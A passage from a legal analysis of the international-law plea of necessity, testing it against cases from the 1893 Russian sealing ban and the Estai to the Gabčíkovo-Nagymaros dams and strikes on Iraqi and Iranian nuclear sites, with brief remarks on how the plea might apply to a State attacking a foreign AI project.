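The fur seal dispute also concerned the high seas. Unrestricted hunting threatened to exterminate a seal population in an area that neither national jurisdiction nor international regulation covered. Russia prohibited sealing in part of the high seas by decree. In February 1893, the year after a Russian cruiser had seized British sealing ships, Russia's foreign minister explained the decree to the British ambassador. He wrote that Russia could not wait because the hunting season was about to begin. He stressed that the measures were provisional and precautionary, and offered to negotiate a longer-term settlement with Britain.

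The Commission treats the seals' natural environment as the essential interest at stake. This makes the case unusual among the older precedents, in which States mainly protected their security or finances. But Russia was also acting for itself, since the seals that bred on its islands were worth money to it. Its letter is more useful on the other conditions for necessity. In it, Russia explained why it had to act quickly, called the measure temporary and proposed a lawful replacement. A modern government drafting a plea could copy this structure.

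Britain and Russia agreed on temporary limits later that year. Britain had a practical reason to agree, because its own sealers would have had nothing left to hunt if the seals had disappeared. But it did not accept that Russia could lawfully ban foreigners from sealing on the high seas. Nobody settled that point, so the plea counts as undecided.

### Canada and the Estai, 1995

A century later Canada made a similar argument about fish and met open opposition. The dispute concerned "straddling" stocks, which live partly inside a State's fishing zone and partly on the high seas. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), to which Canada and the European Community both belonged, set conservation measures for the high-seas part, but Canada thought these had proved ineffective. In 1994 it passed a law declaring that the straddling stocks of the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, were "threatened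 with extinction" and that urgent action was necessary. In March 1995 Canadian officials boarded and seized the Spanish trawler Estai on the high seas.

The European Community protested that nothing could justify the arrest. Spain argued that conservation could not excuse the arrest because it violated the NAFO treaty, to which Canada was a party. Canada replied that the arrest had been necessary to stop Spanish overfishing of Greenland halibut. In 1998 the International Court of Justice found that it could not hear Spain's suit, because in May 1994, while preparing its law, Canada had excluded disputes over such measures from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The exclusion suggests that Canada did not expect its argument to do well in court.

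The parties had already settled the practical dispute. In an agreed minute of April 1995, Canada undertook to release the Estai and to stop applying its regulations to Spanish and Portuguese vessels in the NAFO area. Both sides expressly maintained their positions on whether Canada had acted lawfully. The plea is undecided, but neither side conceded anything on the law, whereas the silence of 1967 left that in doubt.

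Canada would have found the only-way test difficult. Its best argument was that NAFO had failed and would improve too slowly to protect the fish. But the Commission's example of a lawful alternative is conservation "through the competent regional fisheries agency". Canada would have had to show that no available step within NAFO would have protected the halibut in time, and dissatisfaction with the existing measures does not prove that. As with the Torrey Canyon, a treaty followed. The UN agreement on straddling fish stocks, adopted in August 1995, strengthened regional management and set out procedures under which a State may board another party's fishing vessels on the high seas.

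### The Northern Ireland Protocol Bill, 2022

The UK government pleaded necessity by name for a breach it had not yet committed. Under the Northern Ireland Protocol, part of the UK's withdrawal agreement with the European Union, goods moving from Great Britain to Northern Ireland faced new checks. The largest unionist party objected and refused to join Northern Ireland's power-sharing government. In June 2022 the government introduced a Bill that would have let ministers disapply much of the Protocol in domestic law.

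On the same day the government published a summary of its legal position. It accepted that the Bill envisaged not performing treaty obligations and that a State could rely on necessity only exceptionally. It argued that the strain on Northern Ireland's institutions and on its social and political conditions had become so serious that legislation was the only way left to protect essential interests. To avoid the bar on self-inflicted emergencies, it added that the peril was not inherent in the Protocol it had negotiated.

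The European Commission rejected the Bill as illegal and took legal action over the UK's existing failures to apply the Protocol. Former Prime Minister Theresa May attacked the plea in the Commons, noting that Article 16 of the Protocol already allowed either side to take safeguard measures against serious difficulties and that the government had not used it. She also doubted that the peril was imminent, since ministers had introduced an ordinary Bill that would take months to pass.

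Both objections are strong. Article 16 was a lawful alternative written for this kind of trouble, and a State cannot skip it merely because it allows less than the State wants. Supporters of the Bill could reply that Article 16 permitted only limited measures, which might not have solved the political problem. But further talks were also possible, and they succeeded. In February 2023 the UK and the European Union agreed on the Windsor Framework, which changed how the Protocol worked. The government then dropped the Bill, which had stalled in the House of Lords.

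The agreement makes it hard to argue that legislation was ever the only way. The government's defenders can say that the threat of the Bill helped produce the agreement, but that would make the Bill a bargaining tactic, which necessity does not excuse. The Bill never became law, and nobody ruled on this plea either.

### Why some acts passed and others did not

| Episode | Who objected | Procedure already available | Outcome |
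|---|---|---|---|
| Russian sealing ban, 1893 | Britain, over the earlier seizures | None | Undecided |
| Torrey Canyon, 1967 | No State | None | Tolerated |
| Estai, 1995 | Spain and the European Community | Measures through NAFO | Undecided |
| Northern Ireland Protocol Bill, 2022 | European Union | Article 16 safeguards and further talks | Undecided |

The Torrey Canyon resembles Mexico's embargo on the Chichester and Portugal's seizure of British property, the two older acts that Britain, as the injured State, let pass. In each case the acting State faced a physical danger, from a fleet, a rebellion or a cargo of oil, that the injured State could see for itself. The injured State also lost little, since a delayed ship, some requisitioned supplies and a broken tanker could be written off or paid for.

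The states whose acts were contested claimed more than Britain did when it bombed the Torrey Canyon in 1967. Russia and Canada tried to decide who could hunt or fish on the high seas, and the UK wanted to stop applying parts of a treaty for as long as it chose. Spain and the European Union had enough at stake to object, because Canada's argument would have affected Spain's whole fleet and the UK's would have affected the EU's single market. They could also point to procedures that both sides had agreed on for the same problem, whereas nobody in 1967 could name a body that Britain should have asked for permission.

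The tolerated cases are too few to support a firm rule, and the limited harm to others would explain the lack of protest whatever governments thought of the law. The pattern still helps predict reactions. A State that destroys something its rival values highly and intends to rebuild can expect the response Canada received in 1995, even if its fears are better founded than Canada's.

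## Whether necessity can excuse armed force

Britain bombed the Torrey Canyon, and Canadian patrol vessels fired warning shots before boarding the Estai, but neither government attacked another State's territory. A government that does so may fail the first test on the checklist, whether it can plead necessity at all. If it can't, the gravity of the peril and the lack of alternatives make no difference. Article 26 rules out the plea when a State has breached a peremptory norm, and Article 25(2)(a) rules it out when the particular obligation excludes it.

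### Rules that shut out the plea

Article 26 applies to all six circumstances precluding wrongfulness. The International Law Commission gives the example that a State that has suffered genocide may not commit genocide in return. The standard for calling a rule peremptory is strict: States as a whole must accept both the rule and that no departure from it is permitted. In 2001 the Commission listed seven rules that clearly met this standard: the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, and the right to self-determination.

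Article 26 does not settle whether a State has broken a peremptory rule. If a government validly invites foreign troops for a lawful purpose, for example, their presence breaches nothing and needs no excuse.

Article 25(2)(a) covers a wider group of obligations, including some in treaties that provide for emergencies. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, lets a State suspend some rights in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not others, such as freedom of thought. A government that suppressed freedom of thought in an emergency could hardly rely on a general plea of necessity, because the Covenant already deals with emergencies.

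In June 1980, Roberto Ago suggested two ways to infer whether a State can plead necessity under a humanitarian convention (International Law Commission, *Summary record of the 1618th meeting*, 1980). If the convention forbids the plea for one obligation, a State can presumably make it for the rest. If the convention permits departure from one obligation in an emergency, a State presumably cannot plead necessity for the others. He warned that the answer depended entirely on interpreting the particular text.

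The main rule on force is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids States to threaten or use force against one another. The Charter's two exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack under Article 51. Ago did not apply his method to the Charter, but his second inference suggests that necessity cannot be a third.

The Commission came close to that view in 2001. It wrote in its commentary that Article 25 is "not intended to cover conduct which is in principle regulated by the primary obligations", and it gave the use of force as a leading example. It also said that Article 25 does not cover whether States may lawfully use force to stop atrocities abroad without the Security Council's approval. On this view, a government must look for any allowance for emergencies in the law on force, and if that law has none, the government cannot rely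 on Article 25 instead. Sloane likewise fears that, in fields with their own rules on necessity, Article 25 might give a State "two bites at the apple".

### The argument about force short of aggression

Some lawyers nevertheless think the plea can excuse small uses of force. They reason that Article 26 bars the plea only for breaches of peremptory norms, that the peremptory norm here is the ban on aggression, and that some uses of force are too minor to count as aggression. A minor use of force would then break only an ordinary rule, and a State could plead necessity for it.

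Ago raised this possibility in his 1980 report, for incidents such as pursuing an armed band across a frontier, forestalling a raid by such a band, or rescuing citizens held abroad by hostile forces. He left the matter undecided, and other members of the Commission pressed him on it. Milan Šahović thought it fundamentally important that the plea not apply to the ban on force, even in cases that were not aggression. S. P. Jagota asked what would follow from acts that broke the ban without amounting to aggression.

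Ago replied that some uses of force on another State's territory clearly broke a peremptory norm, but that ruling out the plea in every case would go too far. He said this would stop a State from entering its neighbour's land to remove a danger of fire to its own territory. According to the summary record, however, he had said earlier at the same meeting that members had agreed that necessity "could in no event justify recourse to armed force".

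These remarks are hard to reconcile unless crossing a border to fight a fire is not armed force. That is probably the best reading, and it weakens the argument. Firefighters who cross uninvited violate their neighbour's territory without attacking it. The example is a good reason to let the plea excuse an unauthorised entry, but a much weaker reason to let it excuse a raid in which soldiers shoot people.

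The texts partly support the distinction between force and aggression. The Commission's 2001 list names aggression, not force in general. The list annexed to the International Law Commission's (2022) draft conclusions on peremptory norms also names aggression. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression also lets the Security Council decide that a first use of force was not aggression because the act or its consequences were not grave enough.

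But the same definition lists invasion, bombardment and blockade as acts of aggression, and adds that no political, economic, military or other consideration can justify aggression. A government that bombs a building in another country therefore has to argue that its bombing was too slight to count as aggression. The Commission's articles on countermeasures create a further difficulty. They forbid a State to answer a wrong by breaking the Charter's ban on force, and then refer to "other" obligations under peremptory norms, which implies that the whole ban on force is peremptory. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the ICJ quoted an earlier Commission statement to much the same effect, but did not plainly adopt it.

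Showing that a use of force does not breach a peremptory norm only overcomes the bar in Article 26. The Charter may still exclude the plea of necessity by implication, which is enough to defeat it under Article 25(2)(a). Much of the dispute about which uses of force breach peremptory norms therefore does not settle whether the plea can succeed.

The best answer to this second obstacle is that the Charter does not deal with every emergency. It barely covers armed groups that attack from the territory of a State that has not attacked anyone, which was roughly the problem Britain faced over the Caroline. *The Plea of State of Necessity*, by Montiel Mogollón (2021), proposes the plea for such cases because the law of self-defence fits them badly. *State Responsibility in Relation to Border Crossings* likewise treats necessity as a more coherent basis than self-defence for using force against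 an armed group in a State unwilling to stop it. The paper concedes that the plea's conditions are stricter than those of self-defence, so critics of such strikes are unlikely to change their minds.

Laursen, in *The Use of Force and (the State of) Necessity* (2004), is more cautious. He concludes that States cannot normally plead necessity for force against "traditional" terrorism but might be able to against a newer kind, though imminence remains a problem for pre-emptive strikes. *The Limited Necessity of Resort to Force* takes the opposite view and treats necessity in this field only as a limit on force that is already lawful. On this view, necessity may excuse a trade barrier but never a military attack. *Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity* takes a position in between, arguing that a State that uses force against a terrorist group, or to stop another government's atrocities, can at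 best try to excuse it afterwards.

As the law stands, opponents of the plea have the stronger argument. A gap in the Charter may be a reason for States to change the rules, but it does not show that they have already agreed to an excuse. Writers who favour the plea need examples of a government that used force, pleaded necessity and persuaded other governments.

### British minesweepers in Albanian waters

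The first relevant case after the war concerned minesweeping, a much milder act than bombing. In October 1946 mines in the Corfu Channel badly damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. Britain wanted to sweep the channel, part of which lay in Albanian waters. Albania refused consent, and an international mine clearance board would not approve a sweep without it. In November the Royal Navy swept the channel anyway, with warships standing by, and cut 22 mines from their moorings.

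Britain defended the sweep before the ICJ as an intervention to secure evidence before the minelayers or Albania could remove it, and also as self-protection or self-help. It did not rely on a plea of necessity as such, but its argument resembled one, since it claimed that the danger was urgent, Albania had not helped, and nobody else would act. In 1949 the judges rejected both defences. They called the alleged right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force" that had no place in international law, whatever the defects of international organisation. They also feared that, in practice, only the most powerful States could use it.

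The judges declared that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty and held that this declaration was sufficient satisfaction, so Britain paid nothing for the sweep. They did not find that Britain had meant to put political pressure on Albania, and they treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance. Albania later had to pay damages for the ships and sailors.

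In 1980, Nikolai Ushakov, the Soviet member of the International Law Commission, suggested that necessity might reduce a State's responsibility without removing the wrong. The Commission did not adopt the idea, but the idea describes what the judges did in 1949 quite well.

The Corfu Channel case did not settle whether necessity can excuse armed force, because Britain did not plead necessity and the judges did not rule on it. It still weakens the argument for excusing small uses of force. The British minesweeping killed nobody, and the mines had already killed people. If a defence based on the defects of international organisation failed on those facts, it is hard to see it working for a bombing.

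### Belgium's two pleas

Belgium has come closest to pleading necessity for military action. The Congo became independent of Belgium on 30 June 1960, and within a week its army mutinied against its Belgian officers. On 10 July Belgium sent troops into action to protect its citizens. A treaty the two governments had just signed allowed Belgian troops to intervene only at the request of the Congolese defence minister, who had not made one. On 11 July the province of Katanga declared its secession, and Belgian forces helped its leaders keep control.

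Belgium invoked necessity, as the International Law Commission recorded in a footnote, but the Security Council did not discuss the matter in terms of that plea and left it undecided. On 14 July the Council called on Belgium to withdraw its troops and agreed to send UN forces. Its members voted down a Soviet amendment that would have condemned Belgium's "armed aggression". An advocate could cite that vote as evidence that States saw a use of force below the level of aggression, but it does not show that they excused it, since the same Council called on Belgium to withdraw.

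Belgium would also have struggled to meet the later tests. Rescuing people under attack might be an essential interest, but supporting the Katangese authorities went beyond what any rescue required.

Belgium made a much fuller argument in 1999. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia that March, without authorisation from the Security Council, to stop Yugoslav forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the ICJ and asked for an order to stop the bombing. Counsel for Belgium argued first that the campaign was lawful, because NATO was not attacking Yugoslavia's territorial integrity or political independence. He then pleaded necessity in the alternative, which none of the other nine defendants did. He described it as a ground for breaking a binding rule to protect higher values from grave and imminent peril.

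Belgium's counsel answered the objection about peremptory norms by arguing that these norms also protected the values NATO was defending, such as the right to life and freedom from torture. The argument is ingenious but probably wrong. The ban on torture obliged Belgium not to torture anyone, but did not require it to bomb a State whose forces tortured people. The Commission's commentary on Article 26 deals with conflicts between a State's own obligations, and Belgium had no obligation to use force. In 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, the ICJ held that a State must act within the limits of international law even when it has a duty to prevent genocide.

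The wording of the rule was also a problem for Belgium. The people in danger were Yugoslav citizens, and in 1999 the Commission's draft still covered only the acting State's own interests. Belgium would have had a better argument under the 2001 text, which dropped that limit.

In June 1999 the judges declared themselves "profoundly concerned" about the use of force but declined to issue the order, because they did not appear to have jurisdiction. In December 2004 they dismissed the eight remaining cases, including Belgium's, for lack of jurisdiction, so they never ruled on Belgium's plea. The other NATO defendants had not adopted it, and in 2000 the Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, rejected any "right" of humanitarian intervention. The Group was addressing a right rather than an excuse, but its statement makes it hard to read the judges' silence as a sign that states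 widely accepted the plea.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

These strikes resemble an attack on a foreign AI project more closely than any rescue does. The attacking government destroys a technology before its rival can use it, and argues that if it waited, it would be too late to act. These governments have had strong reason to find a legal defence, and they have pleaded self-defence.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel reported the raid to the Security Council the next day. On 12 June its ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the Council that Israel had acted in self-preservation and exercised its right of self-defence under general international law and Article 51. Israel argued that the reactor would soon be operating, and that bombing it then could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

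Israel could have used the same facts to plead necessity, since it claimed a threat to its existence, little time left to act and failed diplomacy. But it did not admit a breach, and the Council did not treat the raid as one that might be excused. On 19 June the Council unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, explained that her government had voted for the resolution solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Even Israel's closest ally therefore found that the raid failed something close to the only-way test.

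In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Neither government pleaded necessity. Israel told the Security Council that it was removing an imminent and existential threat. In a letter of 27 June, the United States described its strikes as collective self-defence, meaning the defence of Israel, and said they were meant to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

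The two governments struck Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of nuclear talks in Geneva, and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (Center for International Policy, 2026), the lawyer Davit Khachatryan finds that no armed attack was in progress and that the Council had not authorised the strikes. He quotes Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as saying that the aim was to "remove the existential threat". Netanyahu was describing a peril, but he did not admit a breach.

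Khachatryan is most worried about the allied response. France, Germany and the United Kingdom called on Iran to negotiate and did not say whether the strikes were lawful, while Australia's prime minister supported them. He thinks such responses lend legitimacy to the idea that a State may attack whenever it judges that a rival might one day become dangerous. That may be true politically, but the responses are as hard to interpret legally as the silence over the Torrey Canyon, since allies have many reasons not to accuse Washington of breaking the law. The allies were also not accepting a plea of necessity, because nobody had made one.

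| Episode | What the acting State argued | What became of the argument | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel, 1946 | Securing evidence; self-help | ICJ rejected it | Undecided; not pleaded |
| Congo, 1960 | Necessity, to protect Belgian citizens | Security Council called for withdrawal | Undecided |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Lawful intervention; necessity in the alternative | ICJ lacked jurisdiction | Undecided |
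| Osirak, 1981 | Self-defence | Security Council condemned the raid | Undecided; not pleaded |
| Iran, 2025 | Self-defence, collective in the US letter | No ruling | Undecided; not pleaded |
| Iran, 2026 | Removing an existential threat, in Netanyahu's words | No ruling | Undecided; not pleaded |

Calling the strikes on Iraq and Iran "undecided" is generous, since they qualify only because the governments that carried them out could have pleaded necessity. A government that claims self-defence does not admit a breach, so its claim adds nothing to the practice behind Article 25. If other governments had accepted Israel's argument in 1981, they would have widened the right of self-defence without changing the law on necessity.

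These governments may have thought the plea was unavailable to them, but they also had other reasons to avoid it. A government that pleads necessity concedes that it broke the Charter, has to defend its own part in causing the crisis, and may have to pay for what it destroyed. Few leaders want to admit that a military operation they are presenting as a success broke the law.

A government that bombed a foreign data centre would have the same incentives, and if it pleaded necessity anyway, it would be making a plea that no court has yet accepted for armed force. The plea would be stronger for an operation that involved no force, because Article 26 and the Charter's ban on force would no longer bar it, and the government's lawyers could go on to argue about the peril.

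## How courts test peril and alternatives: Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, Saiga and the Wall

A State that pleads necessity has to prove its peril and show that it had no lawful way to deal with it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) examined both conditions most fully in 1997, when it rejected Hungary's plea over the Danube dams. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected a plea by Guinea, and in 2004 the ICJ considered whether necessity could excuse the wall Israel was building in the West Bank. Hungary's case is the most useful of the three because its government had a serious worry, some scientific support and a partner willing to negotiate.

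### The dams

On 16 September 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then under communist rule, signed a treaty to build dams, locks and power stations on a stretch of the Danube about 200 kilometres long, between Bratislava and Budapest. The works were meant to generate electricity, help shipping and control floods. The two states would split the costs and the power equally and own the main works together. They promised to protect the river's water quality, fisheries and surrounding nature. They defined the project as a "single and indivisible" system, so neither could complete it alone.

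A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, was to create a reservoir of 60 square kilometres. A canal in Czechoslovakia would then divert most of the river from its old bed to a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo. Engineers planned to run the station mainly in "peak mode", holding the water back and releasing it through the turbines twice a day, when people used the most electricity. A second dam, at Nagymaros in Hungary, was to even out the resulting rise and fall of the river downstream and have its own 158-megawatt power station.

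Work began in 1978. In 1983 Hungary asked for a slower timetable, mainly to save money, and the two governments postponed the power stations by four years. In February 1989, again at Hungary's request, they brought the finishing date forward by 15 months, to 1994.

By then many Hungarians, including some scientists, opposed the project. On 13 May 1989 the government suspended work at Nagymaros until the end of July so that experts could study it. It also told ministers to look for ways of replacing the lost electricity and of "minimising claims for compensation". In July it extended the suspension to the end of October and stopped preparations for closing the river at Dunakiliti. On 27 October it abandoned Nagymaros.

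Work was far less advanced at Nagymaros, where the builders had put up dykes and a temporary coffer-dam but not the dam itself. In the other sector, the dam at Dunakiliti was 90 per cent complete and the one at Gabčíkovo 85 per cent. Hungary promised in early June to finish that sector on time, but stopped work there six weeks later.

The two prime ministers met three times that year without reaching agreement, although their governments were not far apart on peak operation, the source of most of the danger. On 30 October Czechoslovakia offered to negotiate environmental guarantees, to limit or even rule out peak operation, and to give Hungary 15 more months to study Nagymaros. In return, Hungary would have to start preparing at once to close the river at Dunakiliti. Hungary answered with a draft treaty under which it would complete Gabčíkovo in exchange for guarantees, and both states would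 abandon Nagymaros and peak operation.

Neither side accepted the other's terms. In 1990 a new Hungarian government called the whole project a mistake, and in May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated. The Czechoslovak president, Václav Havel, called the dams a "totalitarian, gigomaniac monument which is against nature", but pointed out that the power station at Gabčíkovo already existed. Czechoslovakia built a substitute dam upstream, on its own territory, and in October 1992 it diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of the Danube into the canal. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up, and in 1993 Slovakia and Hungary agreed to take it to the ICJ.

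### What Hungary feared

Hungary predicted harm to a wetland and to Budapest's drinking water. The wetland, the Szigetköz, lay on Hungary's side of the old riverbed. Under the plan, only 50 cubic metres of water a second would normally have stayed in that bed, rising to 200 in the growing season. Hungary argued that the groundwater would sink, that stagnant water from the reservoir would spoil what remained, and that the floodplain's plants and animals would die out. Two-thirds of Budapest's water came from wells along the river, and Hungary said the dam at Nagymaros would scour the riverbed downstream and damage the wells.

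Slovakia replied that Hungary had assumed extreme operating conditions, although the two governments had never agreed how to run the station in peak mode. It accepted that ecological problems could have arisen, but thought engineers could have remedied most of them, for example with underwater weirs to keep water in the river's side-arms.

Slovakia also argued that a State could suspend a treaty only on grounds provided by the law of treaties, which did not include necessity. The Court held that treaty law determines whether a treaty still binds a State, while the law of responsibility determines what follows if the State does not perform it. Hungary could therefore plead necessity for stopping work. Both sides accepted the International Law Commission's 1980 draft article on necessity as the test.

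Hungary acknowledged that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded, and it had told Czechoslovakia that it was willing to pay. The judges noted this but gave it no weight when they tested the plea. They were right, because an offer of money does not prove that a danger exists or that a State had no other way to avert it.

### Certain dangers and feared ones

The judges dealt briefly with the essential interest and then turned to the peril. They reasoned that "peril" implies a risk rather than damage that has already happened, but that the State must establish that risk at the time it acts.

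A distant peril still counts as imminent if the harm is "certain and inevitable", so the judges did not reject Hungary's plea just because the danger was slow to develop. "Inevitable" must mean inevitable unless the State acts, since a breach could not save an interest that would be lost anyway.

A distant danger therefore seems to need stronger proof than a near one. Suppose engineers find a widening crack in a dam and expect heavy rain within days. They cannot tell whether the dam will hold, but they have established an imminent risk. If instead the dam is sound but a government fears that silt will weaken it over forty years, the government must show that this will happen, and a good argument that it could happen is not enough.

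Hungary's own documents weakened its plea the most. In June 1989 its deputy prime minister told his Czechoslovak counterpart what the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had found. The Academy considered the risk of building the dams as planned unacceptable, but admitted that "we do not have adequate knowledge" of the consequences and could not say that harm would certainly follow. Its committee reported that a trustworthy forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was completed. The judges found no sign in the report that the committee knew of a definite danger, even a long-term one.

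At Nagymaros, the dangers from the upstream reservoir depended on how far the operators used peak mode, and the governments had not yet settled the operating rules. The judges were not persuaded that the reservoir would have caused grave harm, and found that such harm would not have been imminent in 1989. The threat to Budapest's water looked more serious and more pressing. But before 1980, contractors digging building materials out of the riverbed in that area had already deepened the river to the level the treaty required. Much of the harm Hungary feared had therefore existed for years, and the project was not its only cause. At Gabčíkovo, the damage would have come from slow natural processes with effects that were hard to assess.

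This reasoning is hard on a cautious government. According to the Academy, Hungary could get the missing proof only by finishing the works and watching the river for five years, and by then the wetland might have been beyond saving. Elsewhere in the judgment, the judges recognised that environmental damage is often irreversible and that States must therefore act to prevent it. They told Hungary and Slovakia to re-examine the power station's effects, but expected them to do so under the treaty, which was flexible enough for them to adapt the project. Whether it was fair to refuse Hungary an excuse therefore depends largely on whether Hungary had workable alternatives.

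### What else Hungary could have done

The judges named two alternatives for Budapest's water. Hungary could have regularly dumped gravel into the river below the dam to replace what the current carried away, or it could have treated river water to make it drinkable. Both governments agreed that treatment was possible. Treatment would clearly have cost more, but the judges held that cost did not matter to the plea.

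Hungary had some control over the water reaching the Szigetköz wetland. The Dunakiliti dam stood on Hungarian territory, and Hungary could have built works there to regulate the flow into the old riverbed and the side-arms. Article 14 of the treaty also allowed either State to take more water than planned if it accepted a smaller share of the electricity, so Hungary could have sent more water to the wetland without breaching the treaty.

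The judges said that Hungary "seemed" able to control the distribution of the water "at least partially", but they did not examine how well these measures would have worked or how much of the wetland they would have saved. A partial remedy is a weak reason to reject a plea of necessity when the State has proved a serious danger. It was enough here because Hungary had not proved one, so this part of the judgment is not a reliable guide to how effective an alternative must be.

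The judges' strongest point was that Hungary had no need to abandon the project, because the talks under way might have led to a review of it and later deadlines. Czechoslovakia's offer to give up peak operation supports this, since most of Hungary's predictions assumed peak operation. In Hungary's defence, the offer came three days after Hungary had abandoned Nagymaros and would have obliged it to begin preparing to close the river. But Hungary could have kept negotiating without abandoning any part of the project.

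Hungary's best case was probably for its first step, an eleven-week pause at a site where work on the dam itself had not begun. Hungary would still have had to prove a peril, but a short pause for study is much closer to what an emergency requires than cancelling half of a joint project. The ICJ ruled on the suspension and the abandonment together, so the case does not show how the court would have judged a more modest measure.

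The International Law Commission later explained this part of the judgment by citing the amount of work already done and money already spent. The judges did not use that argument when they listed Hungary's alternatives; they discussed the vast investments when they turned to Czechoslovakia's difficulties after Hungary stopped work. The difference matters because if past spending counted against a plea, a State could lose its excuse merely by noticing the danger late.

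A slow danger makes the two conditions hard to meet together. A State that proves a disaster is certain in twenty years satisfies the imminence test, but it must then explain why twenty years is too short for engineers and diplomats to find a lawful solution. It would need to show that it was about to lose its chance to prevent the harm, even though the harm was far away. Hungary could not show that in 1989, when the parties had not yet closed the river or agreed on operating rules.

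### How Hungary had contributed

The judges also held that Hungary would have lost even if it had proved a state of necessity, because it had helped to bring the situation about "by act or omission". They noted that Hungary had signed the treaty after both countries had carried out many studies, so it presumably understood the project as well as anyone then could. Both governments had also considered the environment, since they had written duties to protect it into the treaty. In 1983 Hungary asked for delay, mainly for economic reasons. In February 1989, when by its own account scientific knowledge had advanced significantly, it asked for the work to go faster, and three months later it stopped work.

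The first of these reasons is too broad, because every State that breaks a treaty once agreed to it. If agreement counted as contribution, necessity could never excuse breaking a treaty. Hungary's conduct in February 1989 is a much better ground, because Hungary sped up works that it would soon call a threat to its capital's water. The judges accepted that Hungary was going through profound political changes that year and that its government may have found it unusually hard to coordinate different views. They did not treat this as an excuse, which fits the usual rule that a State answers for the acts of its successive governments.

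The International Law Commission cited Hungary's case in 2001 when it limited the bar to substantial contributions, but it did not say which of Hungary's acts had been substantial. The judges had not distinguished substantial contributions from lesser ones, and had said only that Hungary had "helped" bring about the situation.

The ICJ also found no need to consider Hungary's argument that Czechoslovakia had failed to research the environmental effects properly and had insisted on continuing despite evident dangers. Nor did it decide whether Hungary should first have used the treaty's own dispute procedure. The judgment therefore gives little help to a State whose opponent made the emergency worse, although nothing in Article 25 or the 1980 draft suggests that one State's fault cancels the other's.

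The judges ruled against Hungary by fourteen votes to one, with only the Hungarian judge, Géza Herczegh, dissenting. They held that Czechoslovakia had also broken the law by diverting the river. They rejected Slovakia's argument that the diversion was a lawful countermeasure, because it was out of proportion to Hungary's breach. They found that the treaty was still in force and suggested that the two countries could cancel their financial claims against each other.

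### A tanker off Guinea

The only-way test was easier to apply in *The M/V "Saiga" (No. 2) Case*, which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) decided in 1999. ITLOS hears disputes under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Saiga was a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats at sea. According to *ITLOS Flags its Intent* (2001), it had Cypriot owners, Scottish managers and a Swiss charterer, and flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

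According to an ITLOS summary (1999), the Saiga left Dakar on 24 October 1997 with about 5,400 tonnes of gas oil. Three days later it supplied three fishing boats about 22 nautical miles from Guinea's island of Alcatraz. By the next morning it was south of the limit of Guinea's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a coastal State controls fishing and other economic resources. Guinean patrol boats arrested it there by force, injuring two of the crew.

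Guinea's law banned importing, transporting, storing or distributing fuel in the country without authorisation. According to the French text of the ITLOS judgment, Guinea applied the ban throughout a "customs radius" extending 250 kilometres from its coast. Saint Vincent argued that the convention gives coastal States no power to enforce customs law throughout their economic zones. Guinea cited its public interest in its defence, mainly the revenue it lost when fishing boats bought untaxed fuel at sea, and the judges considered whether necessity could excuse its actions.

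In *Saiga*, the tribunal took the conditions for necessity from the ICJ's 1997 judgment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* and found that Guinea had not met them. Guinea had produced no evidence of a grave and imminent peril to its essential interests. The tribunal added that, however essential the tax revenue might be, nobody could suggest that extending customs law into the exclusive economic zone was the only way to protect it.

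The judges named no other method, but Guinea had written one into the same fuel law. Any owner of a fishing boat with a Guinean licence who bought fuel from an unauthorised seller faced one to three years in prison and a fine of twice the fuel's value. Guinea could have put pressure on the boats it licensed, for example by refusing to renew their licences, instead of chasing a tanker that owed it no customs duties. In 2014 ITLOS partly confirmed this in the case of another tanker, the Virginia G, when it held that coastal States may regulate the refuelling of foreign boats that fish in their economic zones, as part of managing the fish stocks. That power would not have let Guinea collect customs duties there, but it would have given it control over much of the trade.

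### Israel's wall

Israel began building its barrier in 2002, after a wave of suicide bombings. Much of the planned route ran inside the West Bank rather than along the 1949 armistice line. In December 2003 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which is authoritative but, unlike a judgment, not binding on States. Israel objected to the proceedings and did not argue the merits. It had defended the barrier as self-defence, so the judges raised necessity themselves.

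The judges answered it in paragraph 140 of the July 2004 opinion, which the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reproduces. They had found that the wall breached obligations under human rights law and the law of occupation. On the material before them, they were "not convinced" that building the wall "along the route chosen" was the only means of protecting Israel's interests against the peril it had invoked.

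The finding covers only a wall "along the route chosen". The judges objected to a wall inside occupied territory when they had seen no proof that a wall elsewhere would have failed. They did not hold that Israel could have managed without any barrier, and they did not reject the plea for lack of peril. In the next paragraph they acknowledged that Israel faced deadly attacks on its civilians and had a right and a duty to protect them.

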